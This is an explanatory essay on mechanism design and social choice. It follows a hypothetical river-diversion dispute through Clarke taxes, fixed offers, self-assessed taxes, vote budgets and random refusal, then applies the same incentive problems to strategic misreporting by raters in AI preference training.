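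In the valley, each household would report its gain or loss, and the AI would divert the river if the gains exceeded the losses. Without the tenth household, the AI would divert the river and the other nine would gain 90. If the tenth household's report stops the diversion, that household would pay 90, the gain the others would lose.

| True loss | Reported loss | What happens | Where the household ends up |
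|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | The river moves | 20 behind |
| 20 | 200 | The river stays and the household pays 90 | 90 behind |
| 200 | 200 | The river stays and the household pays 90 | 90 behind |
| 200 | 20 | The river moves | 200 behind |

In both cases, the household does best by reporting its true loss. The charge for blocking the diversion has to be exactly 90, which is what everyone else in the valley would gain from it. If the charge were 50, a household that would lose 70 would pay to block the diversion, even though the valley as a whole would gain 20 from it. If the charge were 150, a household that would lose 120 would let the diversion through, even though it would do the valley more harm than good.

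But objectors no longer have a veto. An honest household with a modest loss bears the 20 without compensation, and one with a grave loss pays 90 to keep what it already had. A sincere objector's payment rises with how much its neighbours want the river.

The neighbours can't keep the 90 either. It has to leave the valley, because sharing it among them would reward exaggeration. If the AI divided it equally among the nine, each would receive 10, but a neighbour who claimed a gain of 50 instead of 10 would raise the tax to 130 and receive about 14.

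People can also cheat together. If the nine neighbours each claimed a gain of 30, their total of 270 would outweigh the grave household's 200. The river would move, and none of them would pay anything, because no single claim would have decided the result. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, acknowledge that these payments keep individuals honest but don't stop even two people from colluding. They add that the incentive to be honest weakens in a large population, where one report rarely changes the result.

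### Restoring the right to refuse

Suppose the households insist that nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo. The AI then can't charge for an objection, so it has to make agreeing attractive.

If the tenth household's loss could be any amount from 0 to 200, the payment has to be 90. If the household would lose 89, the river should still move, because the neighbours would gain 90, but the household will agree only if it is paid at least 89. Any household with a smaller loss could claim 89 too, so the AI has to pay the same 90 to every household that lets the river move. A household with a loss of 20 then gains 70 overall and has no reason to exaggerate, because a claim above 90 would stop the diversion and lose it the payment.

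The AI can't collect this money from the neighbours without giving them a reason to lie. If the tenth household would lose 20, any eight neighbours gain enough to outweigh that loss, so any one neighbour could claim to gain nothing and the river would still move. If the AI charged only the neighbours who reported a gain, nobody would report one. None of the nine is decisive, so none owes anything, and the whole 90 has to come from outside the valley.

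| Tenth household's loss | Valley's gain from moving the river | Tenth household receives | The other nine pay | Outside subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 85 | 5 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 89 | 1 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 200 | The river stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss is 85, every neighbour is decisive, because the other eight gain only 80 in total. Each neighbour pays 5, the difference between the loss and the others' gain.

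Whenever the river moves in these examples, the subsidy exceeds the valley's gain, so the residents couldn't repay it from what they gain. Taxpayers elsewhere, who have no veto, might have to cover it. The subsidy would also be easy to abuse. If the nine neighbours each claimed a gain of 1,000, the tenth household would receive 9,000, which all ten could share.

The figure of 90 assumes that the AI doesn't know either side's stakes. If everybody knew that each neighbour gained 10, the AI could charge each of them 10 and pass the money on, though they would then gain nothing from the diversion. If everybody also knew that the tenth household would lose either 20 or 200, a single final offer of 27 would keep that household honest.

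### Four aims that conflict

An ideal rule would make honesty everyone's best choice, approve exactly the worthwhile actions, leave nobody worse off for taking part and need no outside money. Economists have proved that no rule can do all of this in general.

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that only payments of the kind Groves proposed can make honesty each person's best choice in every situation and always lead to an efficient result. Holmstrom (1979) extended this to narrower sets of possible values, as long as each set forms a connected range. He also gave an example without a connected range, where other payments may work. This is why knowing that the loss is either 20 or 200, with nothing in between, can make the valley's problem much easier.

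Groves's payments generally raise too much money or too little, even if everyone has to take part. The budget can balance if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average, assuming others are honest too. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that some people would then prefer not to take part, given what they know about their own stakes.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the conflict remains even with one buyer and one seller. They assumed that each side's value is private and independent of the other's, and that each value could lie anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's range. Suppose a single neighbour wants the river, and that his gain and the tenth household's loss are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Diverting the river whenever his gain exceeds the household's loss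 would gain the pair 16.7 on average across all cases, but it would take an average subsidy of at least 16.7, which is the entire gain.

Without a subsidy, the best possible rule moves the river only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 25. It completes just over half of the worthwhile deals but achieves about 84% of the possible benefit, because the deals it misses are the least valuable.

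The pair can achieve this result by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the neighbour's price is higher. The household will overstate its loss, and the neighbour will understate the gain. If the household would lose 20 and the neighbour would gain 90, the household asks for about 38, the neighbour offers about 68, and they settle on 53. But if the household would lose 60 and the neighbour would gain 80, the household asks for 65, the neighbour offers about 62, and a worthwhile deal fails.

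An AI could stop the lying by asking both sides for their true figures and adjusting them as each side would have done by exaggerating. Neither side would gain by misreporting, but the deals that fail when both sides exaggerate would still fail. Stopping exaggeration is therefore not enough to secure every worthwhile agreement.

The valley has to decide what to give up:

| What the valley gives up | Arrangement | Effect on the tenth household |
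|---|---|---|
| The right to refuse | Clarke tax | It bears a loss of 20, or pays 90 to avoid a loss of 200 |
| Paying its own way | Outside subsidy | It receives 90 or keeps the river |
| Some worthwhile diversions | One fixed offer of 27 | It accepts if it would lose less than 27, and otherwise keeps the river |

The fixed offer suits a unanimity rule best, but households that would lose between 27 and 90 will sincerely refuse it, and the valley will go without those diversions. A higher offer would persuade more of them to accept but leave less for the neighbours. With an offer of 60, each neighbour would pay 6.67 and keep 3.33.

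Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) explain in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* that a price fixed from outside avoids the conflict if people want only the trades that both sides accept at that price. They show that the conflict returns when people trade several units or several kinds of goods. An AI that could divert a third, half or all of the water would probably face the same conflict, which is a reason to propose a single plan to the households.

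Keeping the right to refuse can be expensive. French villages, unlike English ones, once needed unanimous agreement to drain marshes and enclose open fields. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may partly explain why farming productivity grew faster in England between 1600 and 1800. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Taxing refused and declared prices

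A tax can discourage holdouts without forcing anyone to sell. One proposal would tax landowners who refuse an offer as though their land were worth the amount they turned down. *Land Assembly with Taxes, Not Takings* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) tested this in a laboratory experiment where each buyer needed four parcels from four sellers. In experimental money, each parcel was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 to its seller, and the set was worth between $300,000 and $1.25 million to the buyer.

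The sellers could discuss their plans by text. The buyer had up to five rounds to make offers, and each extra round reduced her earnings by five percentage points but cost the sellers nothing. Under the ordinary tax, a seller who kept his land paid $10,000. Under the refusal tax, he paid 10% of the highest offer he had rejected, so turning down $135,000 meant a tax of $13,500.

In a separate test by the same researchers, sellers declared their own prices under a self-assessed tax. *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* explains that owners ordinarily have a reason to hide what their property is worth to them, both when a government taxes it and when it wants to take it. Under self-assessment, an owner names a price, pays tax on it and must sell to any authorised buyer who offers that much, so naming a high price raises the tax and naming a low one risks an unwanted sale.

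The economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman worked out a tax under which an owner does best by declaring her true value. Suppose the price she declares has a 30% chance of attracting a buyer. Raising it by $1 brings in another $0.30 on average, so the tax should also rise by $0.30. The extra tax then cancels the extra revenue, and the higher price makes her more likely to miss a profitable sale.

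Winn and colleagues give the results for 30 negotiations under each tax, 24 of which could have produced a worthwhile deal:

| | Ordinary tax | Refusal tax | Self-assessed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who held out | 48.3% | 51.7% | 94.2% |
| Average amount they held out for | About $54,000 | About $26,000 | About $74,000, or $42,000 without one extreme group |
| Worthwhile deals completed | 50% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
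| Share of possible gains achieved | 41.1% | 50.2% | 92.3% |

The refusal tax didn't make holding out less common, but it halved the amounts involved. Buyers also gave up less often. But most of the extra deals offered little gain, and the increase in total gains was not statistically significant. The sellers' total gain fell from about $3.5 million to $1.5 million, while the buyers' rose from about $0.2 million to more than $3 million. Only the buyers' change was statistically significant.

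The refusal tax also falls on people who aren't bluffing, such as a family that would refuse any offer. At a rate of 10%, a household in the valley that turned down 27 would pay 2.7, which is a weak deterrent for someone hoping for 89. The family's neighbours could raise its bill by making higher offers that they knew it would refuse.

Self-assessment produced much larger gains, even though nearly all the sellers exaggerated. Each seller, acting alone, would have done best by being honest. Sellers could have gained by exaggerating together, because higher prices from a seller's neighbours reduced his own tax, but participants discussed this advantage in only three of the 30 groups. Most sellers seem to have assumed that the aim was to sell for more than their land was worth. An AI that relies on a mathematical proof that honesty is people's best choice must also make sure they understand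 why.

The gains didn't all come from the tax, either. In the self-assessment test, a computer played the buyer, and negotiations lasted only one round. Winn and colleagues attribute 46.7% of the difference between self-assessment and the ordinary tax to the cost of delay. In 2022 experiments by DeSantis and colleagues, the comparison group also declared prices, but its declarations didn't affect its taxes. Basing taxes on the declarations made no lasting, statistically significant difference. Deals were still much more common under self-assessment than in earlier experiments where buyers had faced costly delay or limited funds. Ending the haggling may therefore matter more than taxing exaggeration, which also favours a single fixed offer.

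Under self-assessment, the household with the graves would have a right to name a price instead of a veto. It could name 200, but it would have to pay tax on 200 even if nobody ever wanted the river.

### Voluntary payments

The households could instead agree on payments among themselves. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studies people who promise one another payments before voting under a consensus rule. An option wins only if everyone ranks it first; otherwise a default stands. He proves that there is always a set of promises that secures the option with the greatest total benefit, leaves nobody worse off than under the default and needs no outside money. Under these promises, no group can do better by changing its promises and votes.

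In one of his examples, five people get 4, 1, 3, 2 and 3 from the default, and 2, 1, 2, 1 and 11 from an alternative. The fifth person promises 2 to the first and 1 each to the third and fourth. The first four are then as well off under the alternative as under the default, and the fifth gets 7 instead of 3, so all five vote for the alternative.

This doesn't overturn the impossibility results, because Kavner's model leaves out private information. The model also assumes that somebody enforces the promises. The payments are easy to find once everybody's gains and losses are known, but in the valley only the tenth household knows whether it would lose 20 or 200.

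The model also leaves little room for holding out. Under Kavner's conditions, a household that would lose 20 would receive exactly 20, and its neighbours would keep the remaining 70. If the payment were higher, they could reduce it to 20 and the household would still vote yes. Kavner accepts that real people may use their leverage. He imagines two people who get nothing by default and can choose one of two deals. The first person gets 1 and the second gets 1,000, or the first gets 2 and the second gets 100. The first person might refuse to cooperate unless the second accepts 100, although this would reduce their combined payoff by 899.

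### When money measures wealth

All these schemes use money to measure how much people care, but what people will pay also depends on how much they have. When Green and Laffont add up the benefits of a project, they assume that extra income matters equally to everyone. If that assumption is false, the Clarke tax can reject a grave objection and accept a modest one, even if both households are honest.

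Suppose money matters five times as much to a poor family as to its neighbours. The family would then pay at most 40 to avoid a loss of 200 on the valley's common scale. It won't pay 90, so the river moves and the valley ends up 110 worse off. If the tenth household is instead rich, and money matters only a fifth as much to it as to its neighbours, it would pay up to 100 to avoid a loss of 20. It therefore pays the 90 to keep the river where it is, and the valley misses a gain of 70.

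The AI could adjust the tax, charging the poor family 18 and the rich household 450. The poor family would then block the diversion and the rich household wouldn't. Each would still do best by reporting its loss honestly, provided that the adjustment didn't depend on what it reported. But the AI would have to know how much money matters to each household. Income is a rough guide to this, and rich people can hide their wealth. A family without savings might also be unable to pay even 18.

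Another possibility is to give every household an equal budget of credits that it can spend only on decisions like this one. The rich household couldn't then outbid the poor one, although the credits would be worth more to a household that cared about few other decisions.

Paying people to agree is better for the poor than charging them to object. A poor family might accept 50 for a serious loss and be better off, because it needs the money so badly. Still, an AI that looked for the cheapest agreement would keep choosing plans that harm poor people, because their poverty would lead them to accept less.

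Compensation in kind avoids part of this problem. If the diversion would dry up a family's well, the AI could provide an equally good water supply, whatever the family's income. This would also discourage bluffing, because a replacement supply is worth a great deal to someone who has lost their water but very little to someone whose well is safe, while a cash payment of 90 is attractive to both. The method works less well if people can sell what they receive, and it fails when nothing can replace the loss.

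### Objections without a price

Some people would refuse any sum, and some would think it wrong even to name one. A family that believes its dead must lie undisturbed might see putting a price on the graves as a betrayal. Under the Clarke tax, the family would still have to state a figure. It could state an enormous one, but it would then pay 90 to stop this diversion and face another charge whenever somebody proposed a new diversion. Under self-assessment, it would have to name a price at which it would give up the graves and pay tax on that price in the meantime.

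If the family left the form blank, the AI would have no good way to fill it in. Entering zero would override people whose objections might be the strongest, while entering an unlimited loss without charging for it would give a free veto to anyone who declined to answer.

A fixed offer with a right to refuse avoids this difficulty, because the person refusing doesn't have to give a reason. In the example from Winn and colleagues, the owner who wouldn't leave his childhood home might have been "feigning his sentimental attachment" to get more money. But if the developer can't improve her offer, pretending won't get him more, so nobody needs to know why he refuses.

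The AI would have to keep to its offer in the same way, even when it could see a better plan that everyone would accept.

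## Vote budgets, linked decisions and random refusal

A final offer leaves only two possible results, so the tenth household gains nothing by pretending. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost any rule with more than two possible results will sometimes reward people for misreporting what they want.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard's theorem concerns rules that turn people's votes or reports into a decision. If at least three results are possible, people may rank them in any order, and no single person always gets their way, then in some situation somebody will do better by misreporting what they want.

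Leaving part of the decision to chance doesn't help much. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) cites Gibbard's later result on rules that use lotteries. If such a rule never rewards misreporting, it is equivalent to picking at random among simpler rules, each of which either allows only two outcomes or lets one person choose from a menu.

The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote because such a vote has only two possible results. Someone who wants the river moved can't get that by voting "no". But the vote can't record how strongly someone objects, since a household that would lose 200 can only vote "no", just like one that would lose 20.

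Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't solve this. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) considers two people choosing between two options. Each cares either a little or a lot, and when they disagree, the one who cares more should win. But both will claim to care a lot when asked, so asking them works no better than tossing a coin.

The Clarke tax gets around the theorem by charging people for changing the decision. An AI that doesn't want to use money can instead give each person a limited number of strong objections to spread over many decisions.

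### Saving votes for what matters

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes a simple way to do this. Committee members receive one new vote at each meeting and can cast it or save it. Someone who abstains from the first two decisions can cast three votes on the third. Casella had the European Union in mind, where she thought a country should have more influence when a fundamental interest is at stake, but should give up some of its later influence in return.

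Her simplest example has two people and two meetings, and how much each person cares about a proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each does best by saving the first vote unless they care more than 0.5. By her formulas, each can then expect a benefit of about 0.28 over the two meetings, compared with 0.25 under ordinary voting and 0 if a coin decided everything. Somebody who could see how much both cared could raise this to 0.33, so saving votes closes a little over a third of the gap between ordinary voting and that result.

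With more people, Casella found cases in which storable votes do worse than ordinary ones. Gains are more likely when the committee is large, its members aren't too polarised or there are many meetings. The best strategy is hard to calculate, but this may not matter much. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), participants cast more votes when they cared more. They didn't follow the theoretical strategy, but the results were nearly as good as the theory predicted.

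In the valley, a household that saved its votes for ten meetings could outvote nine neighbours who cast one each. So it could stop roughly one plan in ten by itself, as long as the neighbours hadn't been saving too. This gives an isolated household some protection, but much less than a veto.

Quadratic voting also gives everyone an equal budget, but each extra vote on the same decision takes more credits than the last. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9 and ten take 100. Suppose a household has 109 credits and faces ten plans, and would lose 200 from one plan and 20 from each of the other nine. If an extra vote is equally likely to change any of the ten decisions, the household does best by casting ten votes against the worst plan, for 100 credits, and one against each of the others, for 9 in total. Its votes are then proportional to its losses. If every vote took 1 credit,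 it would do best to put all 109 on the worst plan, and nobody would learn anything about its losses from the rest.

But a household that would lose 2,000 from one plan and 200 from each of the others would cast the same votes. An equal budget shows which decisions matter most to each household, but not which household cares most about a decision. Households also gain by working together, because one household spends 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten households casting one vote each spend only 10 in total. A bluffer would therefore gain by inventing neighbours or recruiting friends.

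### Ten decisions and two strong objections

Jackson and Sonnenschein go further than storable votes by fixing how often people may report each strength of feeling. A person who is likely to care a lot about half of all decisions must say they care a lot about exactly half. In the paper's two-person example, separate votes give the wrong result half the time when the two people disagree and one cares more. If they instead vote on two decisions together, and each must call one important and the other unimportant, the error rate falls to a quarter. Each person only has to say which decision matters more to them, not how much they care compared with the other person.

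Suppose the valley faces ten plans, each worth 90 to the nine neighbours. Each plan has an independent 20% chance of costing the tenth household 200, and otherwise costs it 20. The household can make two strong objections, each of which stops one plan. Nobody can pay the household to change its mind.

If two plans would cause grave losses, the household has every reason to object to those two. Using a strong objection on a modest plan instead would save it 20 and cost it 200. The AI doesn't need to judge its sincerity. But the household won't always have exactly two grave losses:

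| Grave losses among the ten plans | How often this happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 38% | The household uses its spare objections to stop plans that are worthwhile for the valley |
| Two | 30% | It stops both harmful plans and no others |
| Three or more | 32% | It can't stop every harmful plan |

On average, the ten plans bring the valley a total gain of 473. The figure would be 340 if the household had no budget of strong objections, and 560 if the AI knew every loss. So the budget recovers about 60% of the gain missed because the AI doesn't know the losses.

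The household with three grave losses is worse off under this improvement. It has told the truth about all three, but the budget covers only two, the average number, so the AI goes ahead with the third. Jackson and Sonnenschein observe that others may conclude that someone who claims extreme needs on every point in a negotiation isn't serious, and an honest but unlucky household would look the same.

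Bad luck matters less with more decisions. With a hundred plans and twenty strong objections, the number of grave losses differs from the number of objections by about 3% of the plans on average, compared with almost 10% with only ten plans. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of decisions grows, the share on which people have to misreport falls towards zero and the results approach those the group would choose if it knew everyone's feelings. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the 2007 paper, but the theorem still holds.

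The proof assumes that one decision doesn't affect how much people care about another, and that somebody knows how often each person will care strongly. Both assumptions are doubtful in the valley. A household with five family graves along the river will suffer serious losses more often than one with none. The rule can give it a larger budget, but then every household has a reason to claim that its losses are usually serious, and the AI would again have to judge whether people are sincere.

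People's feelings must also be independent of one another's. When more than two people take part, Jackson and Sonnenschein guard against collusion by looking for groups whose reports match too closely and replacing those reports with random ones. Neighbours who draw water from the same stretch of river may honestly object to the same plans, and this check could mistake their agreement for collusion.

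A budget also takes away the veto. Jackson and Sonnenschein restore something like it by letting anyone reject the whole package after seeing the results. If anyone does, the status quo stays for every decision. Suppose the tenth household now receives 27 for each plan that goes ahead. If two of the ten plans would cause it grave losses, it stops both, gains 56 from the other eight, and accepts the package. If three would, it gains 49 from the seven modest plans but loses 173 on the third grave one, so it rejects the package and the valley loses all ten plans. On these figures, the household would want to reject the package 32% of the time with ten decisions, 19% with a hundred and less than 1% with a thousand, though few valleys make that many decisions about a river.

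A household with only modest losses can also threaten to withdraw unless its neighbours pay it more. The theorem leaves out this kind of bargaining, and the threat is worse than an ordinary bluff because it puts every plan at risk.

If plans arrive one at a time, a household may also use up its strong objections early and have none left for the plan that would flood its graves. An AI that set the agenda could cause this deliberately by proposing two unpleasant plans before the one it wanted. Casella avoids this problem by assuming in the model that nobody controls the agenda. The households would need a similar guarantee, such as seeing all ten plans before they use any objections.

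### Refusing unfair demands at random

Budgets can't help with a single decision. For that case, Yudkowsky suggests in a work of fiction that people should randomly accept or refuse an unfair demand, refusing often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

Suppose two people must agree on how to divide 12 tokens, and both get nothing if they fail. A fair share is 6. If one of them demands 7, the other should accept with a probability just under 6/7. Demanding 7 then earns slightly less than 6 on average, so asking for 6 would have been better. A demand for 8 should succeed just under 6/8 of the time, and a demand for 11 just under 6/11.

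Always refusing unfair demands would also discourage them, but it would prevent every deal between people who honestly disagree about what is fair. Under the random rule, someone who thinks 7 is fair still gets a deal about 86% of the time. The odds of a deal depend only on the demand, so a household can't improve them by binding itself to a high price.

Now suppose the AI knows that the tenth household would lose 20. Moving the river would produce a net gain of 70. If the household and its neighbours as a group split this equally, each side gains 35, so the household's fair price is 55. If the household demanded 85 and the AI accepted, it would gain 65. The AI should therefore accept that demand with a probability just under 35/65, or 54%. The household would then gain slightly less than 35 on average, so it would do slightly better by being honest.

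The valley loses whenever the AI carries out its threat to refuse. If the household demands 85 anyway, the river stays where it is 46% of the time, and the valley loses 32 on average. The figures also depend on what counts as fair. If all ten households should gain equally, the tenth household's fair gain is only 7, and a demand for 85 should succeed less than 11% of the time.

Refusals must also be final. Suppose the AI rejects the demand for 85 and then offers the fair price of 55, because both sides would still gain from a deal. The household then has a 54% chance of gaining 65 and otherwise gains 35, for an average of about 51. That is much more than it would get by asking for 55 at the start. An AI that can always think of another offer would find it hard to keep its refusals final.

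A more basic flaw in the rule is that the AI needs to know the household's loss to calculate the odds. Suppose the household would really lose 60. The net gain from moving the river is then 30, a fair share is 15 and the household's fair price is 75. If the AI still thinks the loss is 20, it mistakes this fair demand for an attempt to gain 55 and accepts it only about 64% of the time.

The mistaken odds even encourage the household to ask for more. If it demands 75, it gains about 9.5 on average. If it demands 90, the AI accepts about half the time and the household gains almost 15 on average, but the neighbours then gain nothing from the deal.

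The AI could take the household's word that it would lose 60, but a household that would lose 20 could then claim the same loss, receive 75 and gain 55 instead of 35. Random refusal therefore works well against a strategic holdout whose loss everyone knows, but the AI can't use it to find out whether a household is exaggerating its loss. It also doesn't apply to a family that wants no payment and refuses, because the family makes no demand for the AI to accept or reject.

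### People who teach an AI what they want

AI developers face the same difficulty when they train one system on the wishes of many people. Fickinger and colleagues study this in what they call multi-principal assistance games. In the version they examine most closely, several people do some work while a robot watches. The robot infers what each person wants, then acts to give the group the greatest total benefit. Each person has a reason to act as if their likes and dislikes were stronger than they are, to pull the robot towards their own wishes. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for one common way of learning from demonstrations, a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration.

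One suggestion is to rely on work that matters to the people who do it. Misleading the robot then makes a person's own work worse, and if they care enough about the results of that work, they never gain by misleading it. Even a smaller personal stake helps. In a vote among three people with three options, one-third of a voter's possible preferences can give the voter a reason to vote tactically. The share falls to one-ninth if voters also benefit as much from the option they vote for as from the option the group chooses.

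In the valley, the AI could spend a year watching how the households use the river before it proposes anything. A household that left a good field unploughed to feign devotion to the riverbank would lose the crop. But if the crop were worth 10, the pretence would still be worthwhile for a household hoping to be paid 89 instead of 27. Watching would also reveal some losses much better than others. A farmer's irrigation shows how much he needs the water, but the AI could learn almost nothing about a family's loss from its yearly visit to its child's ashes.

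Language models usually learn from simpler evidence. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in an idealised setting, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. A rater can therefore help her favourite answer win by marking its closest rival as worse than answers she thinks are terrible. An and Du argue that developers should design the collection of feedback with such tactics in mind, choosing whom to ask and how to combine the replies.

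*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that estimates each rater's values and aims for the greatest average benefit. In the worst case, one dishonest rater who disagrees with everyone else can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody.

They also show, by an argument based on Gibbard's theorem, that complete protection against misreporting can greatly reduce the total benefit. Any training method that never rewards misreporting can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total, where *k* is the number of people.

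Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that only approximately removes the reward for lying. It estimates each person's values separately and takes the median (the middle value) on each feature, with a cautious allowance for errors in the estimates. Under their assumptions, people gain less by lying as the method collects more data from each of them. If the number of people also grows, the results approach the best possible.

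A median resists exaggeration because making an extreme report more extreme doesn't move the middle. If nine households in the valley report a gain of 10 and the tenth reports a loss, the median is a gain of 10 whether that loss is 20 or 200. The average would be a gain of 7 in the first case and a loss of 11 in the second. Using the median would keep the modest household's bluff from working, but the river would also be moved over the grave household's objection every time.

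Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find the same trade-off in a different way. They assume that a person's overall benefit is the sum of the benefits from each choice the AI makes. Nobody then gains by misreporting if the AI settles each choice by a separate vote that counts only which side each person is on. The same is true if the AI picks a person at random and does what they want. A single model can reproduce the average effect of that lottery by varying its answers, so developers wouldn't need a separate model for each person.

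They also identify an idealised case in which ordinary training is already immune to misreporting. Honest raters must always choose the answer they prefer, the model must face the same questions in use as in training, and it must give each answer as often as raters chose it. Such a model reflects only which answers people prefer, not how strongly they prefer them. If the model instead always gave the highest-scoring answer, a small change in the scores could change its behaviour completely.

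Choosing a person at random can produce almost none of the possible benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this happens when a few people care very strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, as in the valley when the tenth household's loss is grave. They didn't find this pattern in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where random choice lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. Those results are encouraging for everyday chatbot answers, but less so for a unanimity rule, whose main purpose is to protect people in the rare cases where the pattern does occur.

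Developers can also limit how much the AI may harm any one person. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, some ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened whether the model maximised total benefit, learned in the ordinary way or followed a randomly chosen person. A limit on harm protected them, though it lowered the average benefit. But developers have to know people's preferences to apply such a limit. If they rely on what people report, someone could gain protection by claiming to be harmed.

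Under ordinary training, a group with slightly more than half the population can get its preferred answer every time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that people may misreport, but they cap the chance that a group can secure for its favourite answer by lying. The cap rises with the group's share of the population. In the strictest version, a tenth of the population can secure at most a 10% chance. A single household in the valley would then have very little power, whether it was bluffing or faced a grave loss.
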